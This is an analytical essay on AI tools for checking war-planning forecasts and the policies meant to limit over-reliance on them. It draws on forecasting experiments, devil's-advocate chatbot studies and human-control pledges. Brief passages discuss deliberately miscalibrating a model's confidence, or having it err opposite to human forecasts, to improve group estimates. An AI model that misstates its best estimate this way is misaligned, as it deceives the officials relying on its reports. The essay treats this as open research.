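Software that helps a minister search for a favourable forecast could also help a leader find the mistakes in his own case for war. The argument for this use is strong because the errors behind optimistic war plans are well known and mostly run in one direction, so even a mediocre adviser could reduce them. A program can search the record of past wars in minutes and assess a dispute from the enemy's side as easily as from its user's. A president can also read its objections without any official having to risk a career by raising them.

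Human estimates also leave a lot of room for improvement. When the NATO officials in Friedman's survey claimed 90 percent certainty, they were right only 57 percent of the time, for an average Brier score of 0.354 (lower is better). Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Even with no information about world affairs, a program that changed every 90 to 57 would have scored 0.245. In the earlier bargaining example, halving both governments' errors tripled the range of settlements they could both accept.

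### Sharpening a commander's intuition

The philosopher Karina Vold argues for AI support in decisions to use force. Political leaders rely on senior commanders to tell them which military options exist and how each is likely to turn out. Vold cites a study based on 30 interviews with current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers. It concluded that they make key planning decisions by professional judgment, discretion and intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted structured procedures or algorithms to check such intuitions, but Vold thinks that intuition is unavoidable when time is short and that AI should strengthen it.

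Vold suggests that a planning system could take in the terrain, the weather, the forces on each side and the civilians nearby, and give the commander a ranked list of courses of action. A US Army handbook allows a commander who is very short of time to develop only one course of action, often chosen by intuition, so even a rough ranking might show him an option he had missed. Other software could draw diagrams to help him picture an operation, or use a smartwatch to warn him that he is too tired or stressed to decide well. Her earlier article, *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming*, proposes similar help with memory, planning and understanding other minds.

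These tools would probably help an exhausted commander more than an overconfident one. Vold points out that intuition improves through practice in settings where people can fail safely and learn why. Nobody gets much practice of that kind in deciding to go to war. A ranked list might also leave out options an optimistic staff never took seriously, such as waiting. Vold sets out possible benefits without endorsing the tools, and leaves readers to weigh those benefits against dangers such as automation bias.

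### Supplying base rates

To correct an estimate, a staff can start with the base rate. The staff describes the planned war, and the software finds similar past wars and calculates how many the attacker won and how long they lasted. Suppose the staff gives itself a 90 percent chance of victory, but attackers won only six of ten similar wars. Averaging the two figures gives 75 percent. A leader who would fight only with at least an 80 percent chance of victory would then decide against the war.

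The method fails if the staff can choose which past wars to compare with after seeing the results. For example, attackers might have won eight of ten invasions of smaller neighbours, but only two of the four in which the neighbour had a foreign supplier of weapons. With software, the staff can easily find both figures and report only the first. They can avoid this problem by agreeing on the comparison before anyone runs the search, though they will still have very few cases.

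The staff's own record may be a better comparison than other countries' wars. If its last dozen operations took on average two and a half times as long as planned, a two-month plan should probably become a five-month one. The staff then doesn't have to decide which historical wars resemble the new one, though it does need records of its old plans.

### Generating rival explanations

People who have settled on one explanation tend to notice the evidence that fits it. An AI system can list other explanations for the same evidence and what an analyst would expect to see if each were true.

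Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that its neighbour is preparing an attack, and satellite pictures then show fuel moving towards the border. If a neighbour preparing to attack would move fuel 80 percent of the time, and one that only feared an attack would do so 60 percent of the time, the pictures raise the chance of an attack only to about 36 percent. They would seem alarming to an analyst who never considered that the neighbour might be afraid, and who therefore had no reason to ask for the second figure.

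Intelligence agencies have long taught a manual version of this method, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a table, mark which evidence contradicts which explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method on intelligence analysts in 2018. Those who had just learned it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging the analysts' answers worked much better, cutting the typical error by 61 percent.

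That result shows that an AI version of a respected technique may not improve judgment. A language model can produce many plausible explanations for almost anything, and a staff that wants a war can use the confusion to justify keeping its first explanation. Using software for the arithmetic is safer, although arithmetic cannot supply an explanation that everyone has missed.

### Arguing the opponent's view

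Governments often fail to see how threatening they look to others. A state that moves troops for its own protection may frighten its neighbour into doing the same, and each then takes the other's response as proof of hostility. In 2024 Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis avoid this kind of misunderstanding. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they think AI's unemotional perspective could help distinguish an adversary's different motives. But they want it to complement human judgment, because a machine cannot feel the fear or trust that influences leaders' decisions.

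A staff could give an AI the adversary's speeches, military exercises and behaviour in past crises, along with the staff's own planned moves, and ask how the adversary would see those moves. People can do this too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy that Khrushchev might settle for a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. But few governments have an adviser who knows each possible enemy that well, and a president may not listen to such an adviser.

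The model's answer may be a stereotype rather than an insight, as the models' advice to North Korea may have been in the tests by Jensen and colleagues. Understanding an opponent better also does not necessarily favour peace, since it may show that he is weak or will never keep a bargain. Such understanding would most clearly reduce overconfidence when a staff has assumed that the enemy will give up quickly and the software finds reasons he would consider surrender worse than a long war.

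James Johnson, in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, fears the opposite effect. He argues that vivid AI-generated scenarios could make extreme escalation easier to imagine, so that leaders think it likely and see fewer ways out. Johnson illustrates his argument with fictional crises, and Holmes and Wheeler's argument is also theoretical. Both could be right about different uses of AI, since a leader who asks why an enemy is afraid will read different material from one who asks for the ten most dangerous things that enemy might do.

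### Tracking forecasts against outcomes

A government cannot learn much from its record of starting wars, but its analysts make many smaller forecasts, such as whether a neighbour will call up reservists this month. Software can store each forecast with its date and probability, then compare it with what happened. If an office gave 100 such events a 90 percent chance each and 57 happened, its true success rate at that level of confidence is probably between about 47 and 67 percent, so a hundred forecasts are enough to expose serious overconfidence. An office can still cheat by choosing easy questions, and skill at predicting call-ups may not carry over to predicting how a war will end.

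Training people to avoid bias is an alternative to correcting their estimates afterwards. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session could reduce six biases relevant to intelligence analysis, including the tendency to look for confirming evidence. A computer game about the biases reduced them by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent two months or more later, while an instructional video reduced them by about 19 percent both times. The biases did not include overconfidence, and the researchers measured them with test questions. But the training was inexpensive and its effects lasted for months, so a ministry should pay more for an AI tool only if it works better than the game.

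AI can also teach people to be less certain. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised first with the right answers, then with an AI system that was correct 94 percent of the time, and finally took a test without help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. A second saw corrected probabilities, which were much more confident, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

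Only the cautious version of the AI improved people's calibration, reducing their average calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. All three groups became slightly better at identifying the cells, by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. People who saw the cautious AI seem to have learned mainly to be less certain in general, with little sign that they became better at telling hard pictures from easy ones.

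For a defence ministry, the most accurate forecasting system may therefore be a poor choice for training people's judgment. If the system is justifiably 97 percent confident most of the time, users may copy its certainty without having its skill. Deliberately understating its confidence could help, but leaders who found out might stop trusting it. Understating it for everyone would also harm people who are already too cautious, such as the Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts were underconfident. The novices also judged more than 200 pictures each, far more than the two or three wars a president may judge.

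### Criticising a plan before approval

A devil's advocate tries to expose weaknesses in a group's preferred choice by arguing against it. People often do this badly because they don't believe what they are arguing, or fear that colleagues will resent them. An AI devil's advocate has neither problem. Staff give it the plan and the discussion so far, and it produces objections or questions.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a chatbot as devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a prediction model that the researchers deliberately trained on biased data. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, questioned the model's advice in some groups and the majority's view in others. The chatbot either made its points once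 at the start or kept responding during the discussion.

Only the chatbot that kept challenging the prediction model's advice significantly improved the groups' accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations. Challenging the majority, which is what a critic of a war plan would usually do, had no significant effect. The one improvement only just passed the usual test for significance, and with four independent comparisons there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one will pass even if nothing works. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of cases the prediction model had learned from, and a new war is more like the unfamiliar ones.

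The groups with the most successful critic performed best but had the lowest opinion of their own performance and teamwork. A leader who judged AI critics by how meetings felt might well get rid of one that helped.

Rank is another obstacle. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and gave seniors and juniors different preferences about whom to promote or which contractor to hire. In one version, a chatbot posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In another, the junior could also send the chatbot private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

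The final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. One senior said of the chatbot's messages, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors rated the process 4.9 out of 7 when the chatbot made its own arguments and 3.8 without AI. When the chatbot relayed their objections, the rating fell to 2.9 and they felt less safe, partly because they watched the group dismiss their views. The choices had no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the seniors should have prevailed.

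*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) found much the same with an AI devil's advocate. One participant in a junior role felt less alone in disagreeing, but another thought disagreeing was not worth the energy if the outcome would be the same. The participants were strangers who role-played senior and junior positions for about an hour. Real ministers might take a critic more seriously because so much is at stake, or less seriously because they have already promised the president their support.

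### Forecasting with an AI assistant

In the largest test of AI-assisted forecasting, even a model instructed to reason badly helped people. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a share index, the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean and the value of the rouble. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster by starting from base rates and weighing the evidence on both sides. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker chatbot that would not discuss forecasts.

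| Average error (lower is better) | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The Bitcoin question was about the network's computing power, but some people apparently gave Bitcoin's price in dollars instead. The overconfident assistant gave very high numbers, which seem to have helped its users avoid that mistake. The researchers dropped the question only after seeing the results. Without it, the superforecasting assistant cut individual errors by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent.

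The group results are more worrying because, with the Bitcoin question excluded, the overconfident assistant almost doubled the error of the group's median forecast even though it made individuals more accurate. When people err in different directions, their errors largely cancel in the median. The assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, and if it pushed many users the same way, their errors would not cancel. Ministers who all consulted the same optimistically biased assistant could therefore reach a worse joint estimate even if each minister's own estimate improved.

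The experiment did not measure overconfidence, because participants gave a single number rather than a range. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment compares good and bad assistants with a weak one, not with unaided judgment. Today's models forecast far better, matching superforecasters on one benchmark, which should increase the benefit for people who use them sensibly.

Many people may not use AI as a check on their judgment. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people in Berkeley forecast economic, business and international events that were also on a public prediction market. She later grouped the AI users by how they had worked. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50 percent would score 25.

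| Forecasters | Number | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly copied the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone | 4 | 5.5 |

The 42 people with access to AI scored about 13.6 on average, barely better than people working without it. Those who used AI to check a guess they had already made did much worse than people with no AI, which is a bad sign for leaders who consult software after making up their minds. Those who reasoned with the AI did better than the models alone, and they scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives.

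This was a small pilot study, and Ming presents it as one. Participants worked in teams of three, so nine people could come from as few as three teams. They also chose their own way of working, so better forecasters may have chosen a better way. The market's prices scored 3.5, so anyone who looked them up could have matched the best group.

Ming also tried a chatbot that asked questions and never gave answers, with a separate group of 30 people. Thirty percent reasoned with it, compared with 21 percent of those with ordinary models, a difference of only a few people. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10. A tool that makes people think may help them, but they may not keep using it.

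### Why several models are not several opinions

A leader might hope to escape one model's errors by asking ten. How much this helps depends on how far the models' errors move together. If n forecasts are equally good and each pair of them has an error correlation of r, the variance of their average is the variance of a single forecast multiplied by

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Suppose ten forecasts each have a variance of 1. The variance of their sum is the ten individual variances plus r for each of the 90 ordered pairs. If r is 0.8, the total is 10 + 72 = 82. Averaging divides the sum by 10 and therefore its variance by 100, which leaves 0.82. The table shows the share of the variance that remains after averaging.

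| Error correlation | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 46% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 80% |

If the correlation between models is 0.8, close to the average of 0.77 that Spiro measured between pairs of leading models, adding more models cannot bring the variance below 80 percent of a single model's.

Averaging models' estimates does not reduce a bias that all the models share. If each model overstates the chance of victory by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, its expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, or 100 + 25 = 125. Averaging ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces this only to 100 + 20.5 = 120.5.

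Consulting a different model can still improve a forecast. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three leading models from different families became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while copies of the same model did not. A person may help more than a second model, because people's mistakes differ more from a model's. If two equally skilled models have errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by 10 percent. Averaging a model's forecast with an equally skilled person's would reduce it by 35 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

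Experiments partly support mixing people and models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 members outperformed groups of only people or only models. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used prediction markets to forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when researchers repeated the work. But there, mixed markets did best only in some fields, and people alone did best in others.

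*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes prompts that would make a model err in the opposite direction from people. The model first predicts whether human forecasts will be too high or too low, then adjusts its own the other way. With an optimistic war cabinet, the model would understate the chance of victory. The average of the human and model forecasts might improve, but the model's number would no longer be its best estimate, and ministers who learned this could reasonably adjust it back up.

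*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a rule that keeps human and AI judgments separate. A person and an AI system answer a question independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. If all three are right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the rule gives the right answer 78 percent of the time. If the first person sees the AI's answer and always agrees with it, accuracy falls to 70 percent. The second person must also be independent, so an aide who knows what the president wants to hear would not be suitable.

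### When correction is likely to work

AI's ability to correct a leader's judgment depends mainly on whether the leader wants correction or cannot avoid it. In Lee and colleagues' study, the seniors could ignore the chatbot and usually got their way. As the earlier example of selective trust showed, leaders who accept only an accurate machine's predictions of victory can start more wars than leaders who ignore the machine.

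Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best evidence against giving the leader's wishes so much weight. Their standard chatbot moderated people's choices even though nobody had asked it for criticism. But people with no strong commitment may accept a correction they didn't look for, while a leader who has massed troops on a border has much more to lose by changing his mind.

The leaders who most need AI to correct their judgment may also be the least likely to use it that way. James Johnson argues in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will handle the same machine advice very differently from leaders committed to a doctrine. Ming's results are consistent with this, since the people who gained most from AI were already unusually humble and curious.

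AI could improve leaders' judgment on average without preventing a war if the most overconfident leaders ignore it. Suppose eight governments overrate their chances of winning by 4 percentage points and two overrate theirs by 25, while their opponents judge the odds correctly and a settlement is possible if the error is no more than 20 points. If AI halves the errors of the eight and the other two ignore it, the average error falls from 8.2 points to 6.6. No war is prevented, because the eight would have settled anyway and the other two still overrate their chances by too much to settle.

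A staff gets two separate judgments to compare only if it records its own estimate before consulting the software and doesn't give the software that estimate. But Ming's worst group had also started with a guess, so recording an estimate first is no protection if the staff only wants the software to confirm it.

Correction also takes time. According to Johnson, leaders in a 2024 game about a Taiwan crisis delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. He considers such delays dangerous in a nuclear crisis, when commanders may need to act fast. But a pause like this usually helps a government deciding whether to start a war, unless its leaders believe the enemy is about to strike first.

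Intelligence analysts meet these conditions better than leaders do. They make many forecasts, learn how most of them turn out and have less reputation at stake in any particular war. AI is therefore more likely to improve the estimates that reach a cabinet than to change the mind of a leader who has already decided. Those estimates can still help ministers who disagree with the leader.

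## Rules and routines meant to limit over-reliance

AI advice is most likely to correct a leader's mistakes when the leader wants to be corrected, and a government cannot count on having such a leader. Researchers have therefore proposed rules for everyone who handles AI advice, such as compulsory training or a second estimate that staff make without AI. Governments have committed to less, and in their most prominent statements they mainly promise that people will stay in control.

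### Promises of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) cites this pledge and a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons.

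The two countries have since discussed AI more broadly. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September 2026 while President Trump resisted curbs. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

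Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes no such agreement but includes Xi's more general call for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the commitment will work.

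These promises could matter for automated defences, but they don't protect against bad advice, because a human always makes the decision when software only advises. A president who invades because he believes a mistaken forecast has kept the promise. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship had also kept it, and everyone who ordered a nuclear strike in the false-warning experiment would have too. Even the American pledge on "informing" the president would allow an official to pass on a machine's warning without questioning it.

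Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. In some jobs, the person should not intervene at all. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy has a basis for this rule because it has watched the computer work through many launches. No government has a comparable record for software that forecasts wars, so none has a similar basis for telling leaders when to defer to it.

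A promise would reduce overconfidence only if it covered what leaders read before deciding whether to go to war. For example, a government could promise to show leaders a forecast of victory only with its range of error and a separate human estimate. Rivals could hardly verify this, but the government would have a reason to keep the promise even if rivals broke theirs, because it would be less likely to start a war it would lose.

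### What governments ask of users

The main international text on automation bias is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States unveiled in February 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, but it is not legally binding. Under paragraph G, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its abilities and limits well enough to make sound judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, confirm that this includes decision-support systems. Shawn Steene helped develop the declaration.

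The declaration fits a decision to go to war less well than a decision about a target. It covers military organisations and their personnel, so it may not apply to a finance minister who reads a forecast in a cabinet paper. It also calls for software to have well-defined uses and to be rigorously tested within them. A developer can define and test a use such as finding vehicles in satellite pictures much more easily than one such as advising whether to invade.

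American policy, as Kahn described it in November 2025, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not direct human control of every step. Commanders and operators remain responsible when a system acts on its own. A Pentagon directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but this requirement would not cover a forecasting program, since it is not a weapon.

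Japan's defence ministry issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The policy lists helping commanders make decisions as one intended use, warns of errors and bias, and requires human involvement. It gives little guidance on how a prime minister should treat AI advice about starting a war.

### The Australian recommendations

From 2022 to 2025, a research project at the Australian National University, with funding from Australia's defence department, dealt directly with the decision to go to war. Erskine collects its 19 policy briefs in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*.

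Toni Erskine, who led the project, wants political and military leaders to learn that the software produces guesses from data and has no understanding. She also wants designers to build in reminders of its limits and avoid making it seem human. The sociologist Jenny Davis would ban automated decisions to use force and give the central role to senior officers and intelligence specialists, with enough technical training to question the software. She does not consider people with mainly technical skills an adequate substitute.

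Other briefs propose new institutions and procedures. Yee-Kuang Heng recommends that Australia's defence assessment staff include a function for challenging AI-enabled analysis, and that agencies practise questioning such analysis before a crisis. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of experts in law, ethics, technology and civil society to advise those deciding on war. Osonde Osoba calls for regular red-team exercises, in which a group acts as an opponent to find weaknesses. The lawyer Ashley Deeks wants open reviews of AI errors in the field, modelled on inquiries into civilian casualties. Deeks also wants contracts that let the defence department see a system's data, training and limits.

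Erskine and Davis also warn that automation bias can become part of an organisation's procedures. If a ministry comes to trust its software, it may allow less time for checking, until officials cannot check properly even if they want to. Neil Renic wants governments to keep some spare time in the process, and to use virtual-reality exercises to find the speed at which people stop reasoning about what they approve.

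Senior Australian officials discussed the proposals in July 2024, but the government does not have to adopt them. The briefs rely mainly on argument and do not rank the measures by how well each would work, though evidence from elsewhere gives some idea.

### Training users

Training is meant for people who misunderstand what the software can do. The best evidence for it is the study in which West Point cadets made less than half as many automation-bias errors as the public. According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, the cadets also scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge and were more likely to look at the software's confidence indicators. But the cadets and the public differed in other ways, so researchers would have to assign officers to training at random to show that it caused the difference.

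West Point made humans and machines a special theme for a whole academic year, but ministers don't have that much time. A short course might do harm, since people with a little background in AI relied on it most in Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment. An afternoon exercise in which software gives a wrong forecast with high confidence may work better, since seeing one such failure protected people in the false-warning experiment.

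### Showing sources and doubt

Readers of the report on the Chinese ship did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A rule requiring every report to show its sources and uncertainty would correct this. In the Israeli targeting study, fuller information changed people's decisions, though not necessarily for the better. The Political Declaration calls for data sources and methods that defence personnel can audit, but this concerns how developers build a system. Staff could comply without marking any claim in a report as coming from the model.

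Staff could mark the claims in a report that a model inferred rather than found in a source. A general "AI-assisted" label would become useless once most reports carried it. Software could add many of the marks automatically, so most of the work would be in tracing the marked claims. For a briefing with 20 inferred claims that each take 15 minutes to trace, checking them all would take five hours, but checking only the three that could change the decision would take 45 minutes.

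A 2024 Alan Turing Institute report for British intelligence proposed short, optional expert briefings just before major decisions that rely on AI-assisted intelligence. Because the briefings would be optional, the leaders who most need one may decline it.

### Units that challenge the advice

A challenge unit is a remedy for groupthink and unquestioned assumptions. The idea is much older than AI. During the Cold War, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment disputed the CIA's estimates of the share of the Soviet economy spent on defence. In 1976, a group of outside experts called Team B challenged the CIA's view of Soviet military strength, and the agency eventually revised its estimates. After the Chilcot inquiry, Britain's defence ministry published a handbook telling staff at every level that they could challenge a plan, and in 2022 it set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge.

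Team B shows that a challenger can change an official estimate without necessarily improving it. Much of what it claimed about Soviet strength later proved exaggerated. Douglas Feith's Pentagon office also challenged the CIA, and he defended its assessments of Iraq and al-Qaeda as healthy criticism. A challenge unit can therefore make overconfidence worse if its members share the leader's hopes. In the experiments with AI devil's advocates, only one version improved accuracy, so there is little reason to think that software would do the job better.

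Leaders can easily ignore the unit if it is in a remote office, but if it works closely with the planners, it may adopt their assumptions. A thorough review could take weeks, but some checks take minutes. For example, the unit could use the test described earlier, asking copies of the model to advise each side and seeing whether their estimates of each side's chance of winning add up to more than 100 percent.

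### Separate estimates and scored forecasts

A staff that records its own estimate before seeing the model's can catch some of the model's errors. Suppose the staff and the model are each badly wrong in 20 of every 100 assessments, and their errors are unrelated. The staff will be right in 16 of the 20 cases where the model is wrong, so comparing the two estimates will expose those 16 errors, while a staff that copies the model will expose none.

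The method requires more reviews, because the staff will also be wrong in 16 cases in which the model is right, leaving officials with at least 32 disagreements to resolve. The separate estimate need not cause much delay, because the model can run while the staff works. Making that estimate also gives analysts practice in a skill they might otherwise lose. In reality, the staff's and the model's errors would partly coincide, especially if both relied on the same intelligence, so the method would catch fewer of them.

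Storing forecasts and scoring them later addresses another problem, trusting a system without knowing how often it is right. Britain has some experience of doing this with people through its Cosmic Bazaar forecasting tournament, in which 1,300 civil servants answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. A ministry could score its software in the same way. Recording a forecast takes a few minutes, but it may take months to learn whether it was right.

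A ministry may switch models before it has collected enough forecasts to judge the first one. If an office makes ten forecasts a month at 90 percent confidence, it needs ten months to collect 100 of them. If the supplier replaces the model after six months, the office is left with a record of software it no longer uses. Asking the new model the old questions would not solve this, because its training data may include the answers. To build a useful record, ministries may have to keep the same model for longer or ask many more short-term questions.

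### Whether there is time to check

Osoba raises a serious objection to all such routines. He describes a hypothetical case in which procedures for responsible AI slow a state's decisions and so weaken its ability to deter an attack. An enemy might strike if it expected to achieve its aim before the state could respond.

The objection is much stronger for a state under attack than for one planning a war. Suppose victory is worth 100 to country A and fighting would bring losses worth 60, so attacking is worthwhile only if A's chance of winning is above 60 percent. Its staff puts the chance at 75 percent. Such estimates are right four times in five, but in the fifth case the true chance is 35 percent. Attacking at once gains A an average of 7. Suppose instead that A spends a week on a review that always catches the error, and calls off the attack if it finds one. The delay lets the enemy prepare,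 which lowers A's chance of winning by three points, but A's average gain still rises to 9.6. Judged only by A's own interests, the review is worthwhile unless the delay lowers its chance of winning by more than about six points.

AI can also free up time for checking. The Air Force's planning tools were so much faster than people that a staff could spend ten minutes questioning a plan and still finish sooner. Horowitz notes that faster detection of a missile launch could give a leader more time to consider whether the warning is real. Whether people would use the time this way depends on their orders, and armed forces that fear a faster rival may use it to act sooner instead.

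### Leaders who skip the checks

A minister can override a rule that exists only inside the ministry. Sienknecht's oversight body would have links to the political and legal systems, which might make it harder to ignore, but it could only advise. A law requiring the government to give a parliamentary committee the separate human estimate before any vote on war would be stronger, but it would not help when leaders use force without a vote.

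Allies provide another possible check. If their officials trust the software less, they may want more time before joining a war. But close allies can make the same mistake, as the United States and Britain did about Iraq's weapons.

### Warnings that cause blanket distrust

Too many warnings could lead people to reject good advice. Horowitz describes how people at first trust a new technology too much, then trust it too little after disappointment or accidents, and with experience come to trust it as much as its performance warrants. His example of too little trust is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and probably harmed their army by adopting them late. But he thinks slightly too little trust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias.

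The views of West Point cadets suggest that people can be cautious about AI without distrusting it entirely. The cadets were about twice as likely as the public to worry about dangerous consequences of AI, yet 87.7 percent of them saw strong benefits in it, compared with 72.5 percent of the public (Defense One). However, they may have been enthusiastic about AI before they arrived at West Point.

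Erskine's built-in reminders carry more risk. If the same reminder appears beside every forecast, it cannot help a leader decide which forecasts to doubt, and a leader who wants war can cite it to dismiss a forecast of defeat. A warning that appears only when the software has few similar cases to learn from would be more useful and harder to misuse.

### Nuclear forces

How cautiously a government uses AI may depend more on how secure it feels than on its rules. Horowitz argues that nuclear states are less likely to integrate AI dangerously into their nuclear forces if they are confident in their second-strike capability (their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). AI might make warning and launch systems faster but less reliable. A state that trusts its missiles to survive an attack has little need for the extra speed, but one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a first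 strike may accept the risk.

Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might therefore find automation relatively tempting. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles would also fit the argument. Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces weaker than America's. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an older example. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. But Perimeter did not use machine learning, and experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test his prediction.

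Horowitz expects insecure states to be less willing to negotiate promises of human control, because they may value an automatic response more than they fear an accident. If he is right, such promises will appeal more to secure states, which have less need for them. AI could make insecure states even less secure by helping rivals track their mobile missiles and submarines, although he doubts that this would be easy.

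His argument does not cover advice about conventional wars. The United States has some of the world's most secure nuclear forces, and it has rapidly adopted AI decision support for other military work. A government that is sure it can deter a nuclear attack may even worry less about being wrong when a forecast predicts an easy victory over a weaker country.
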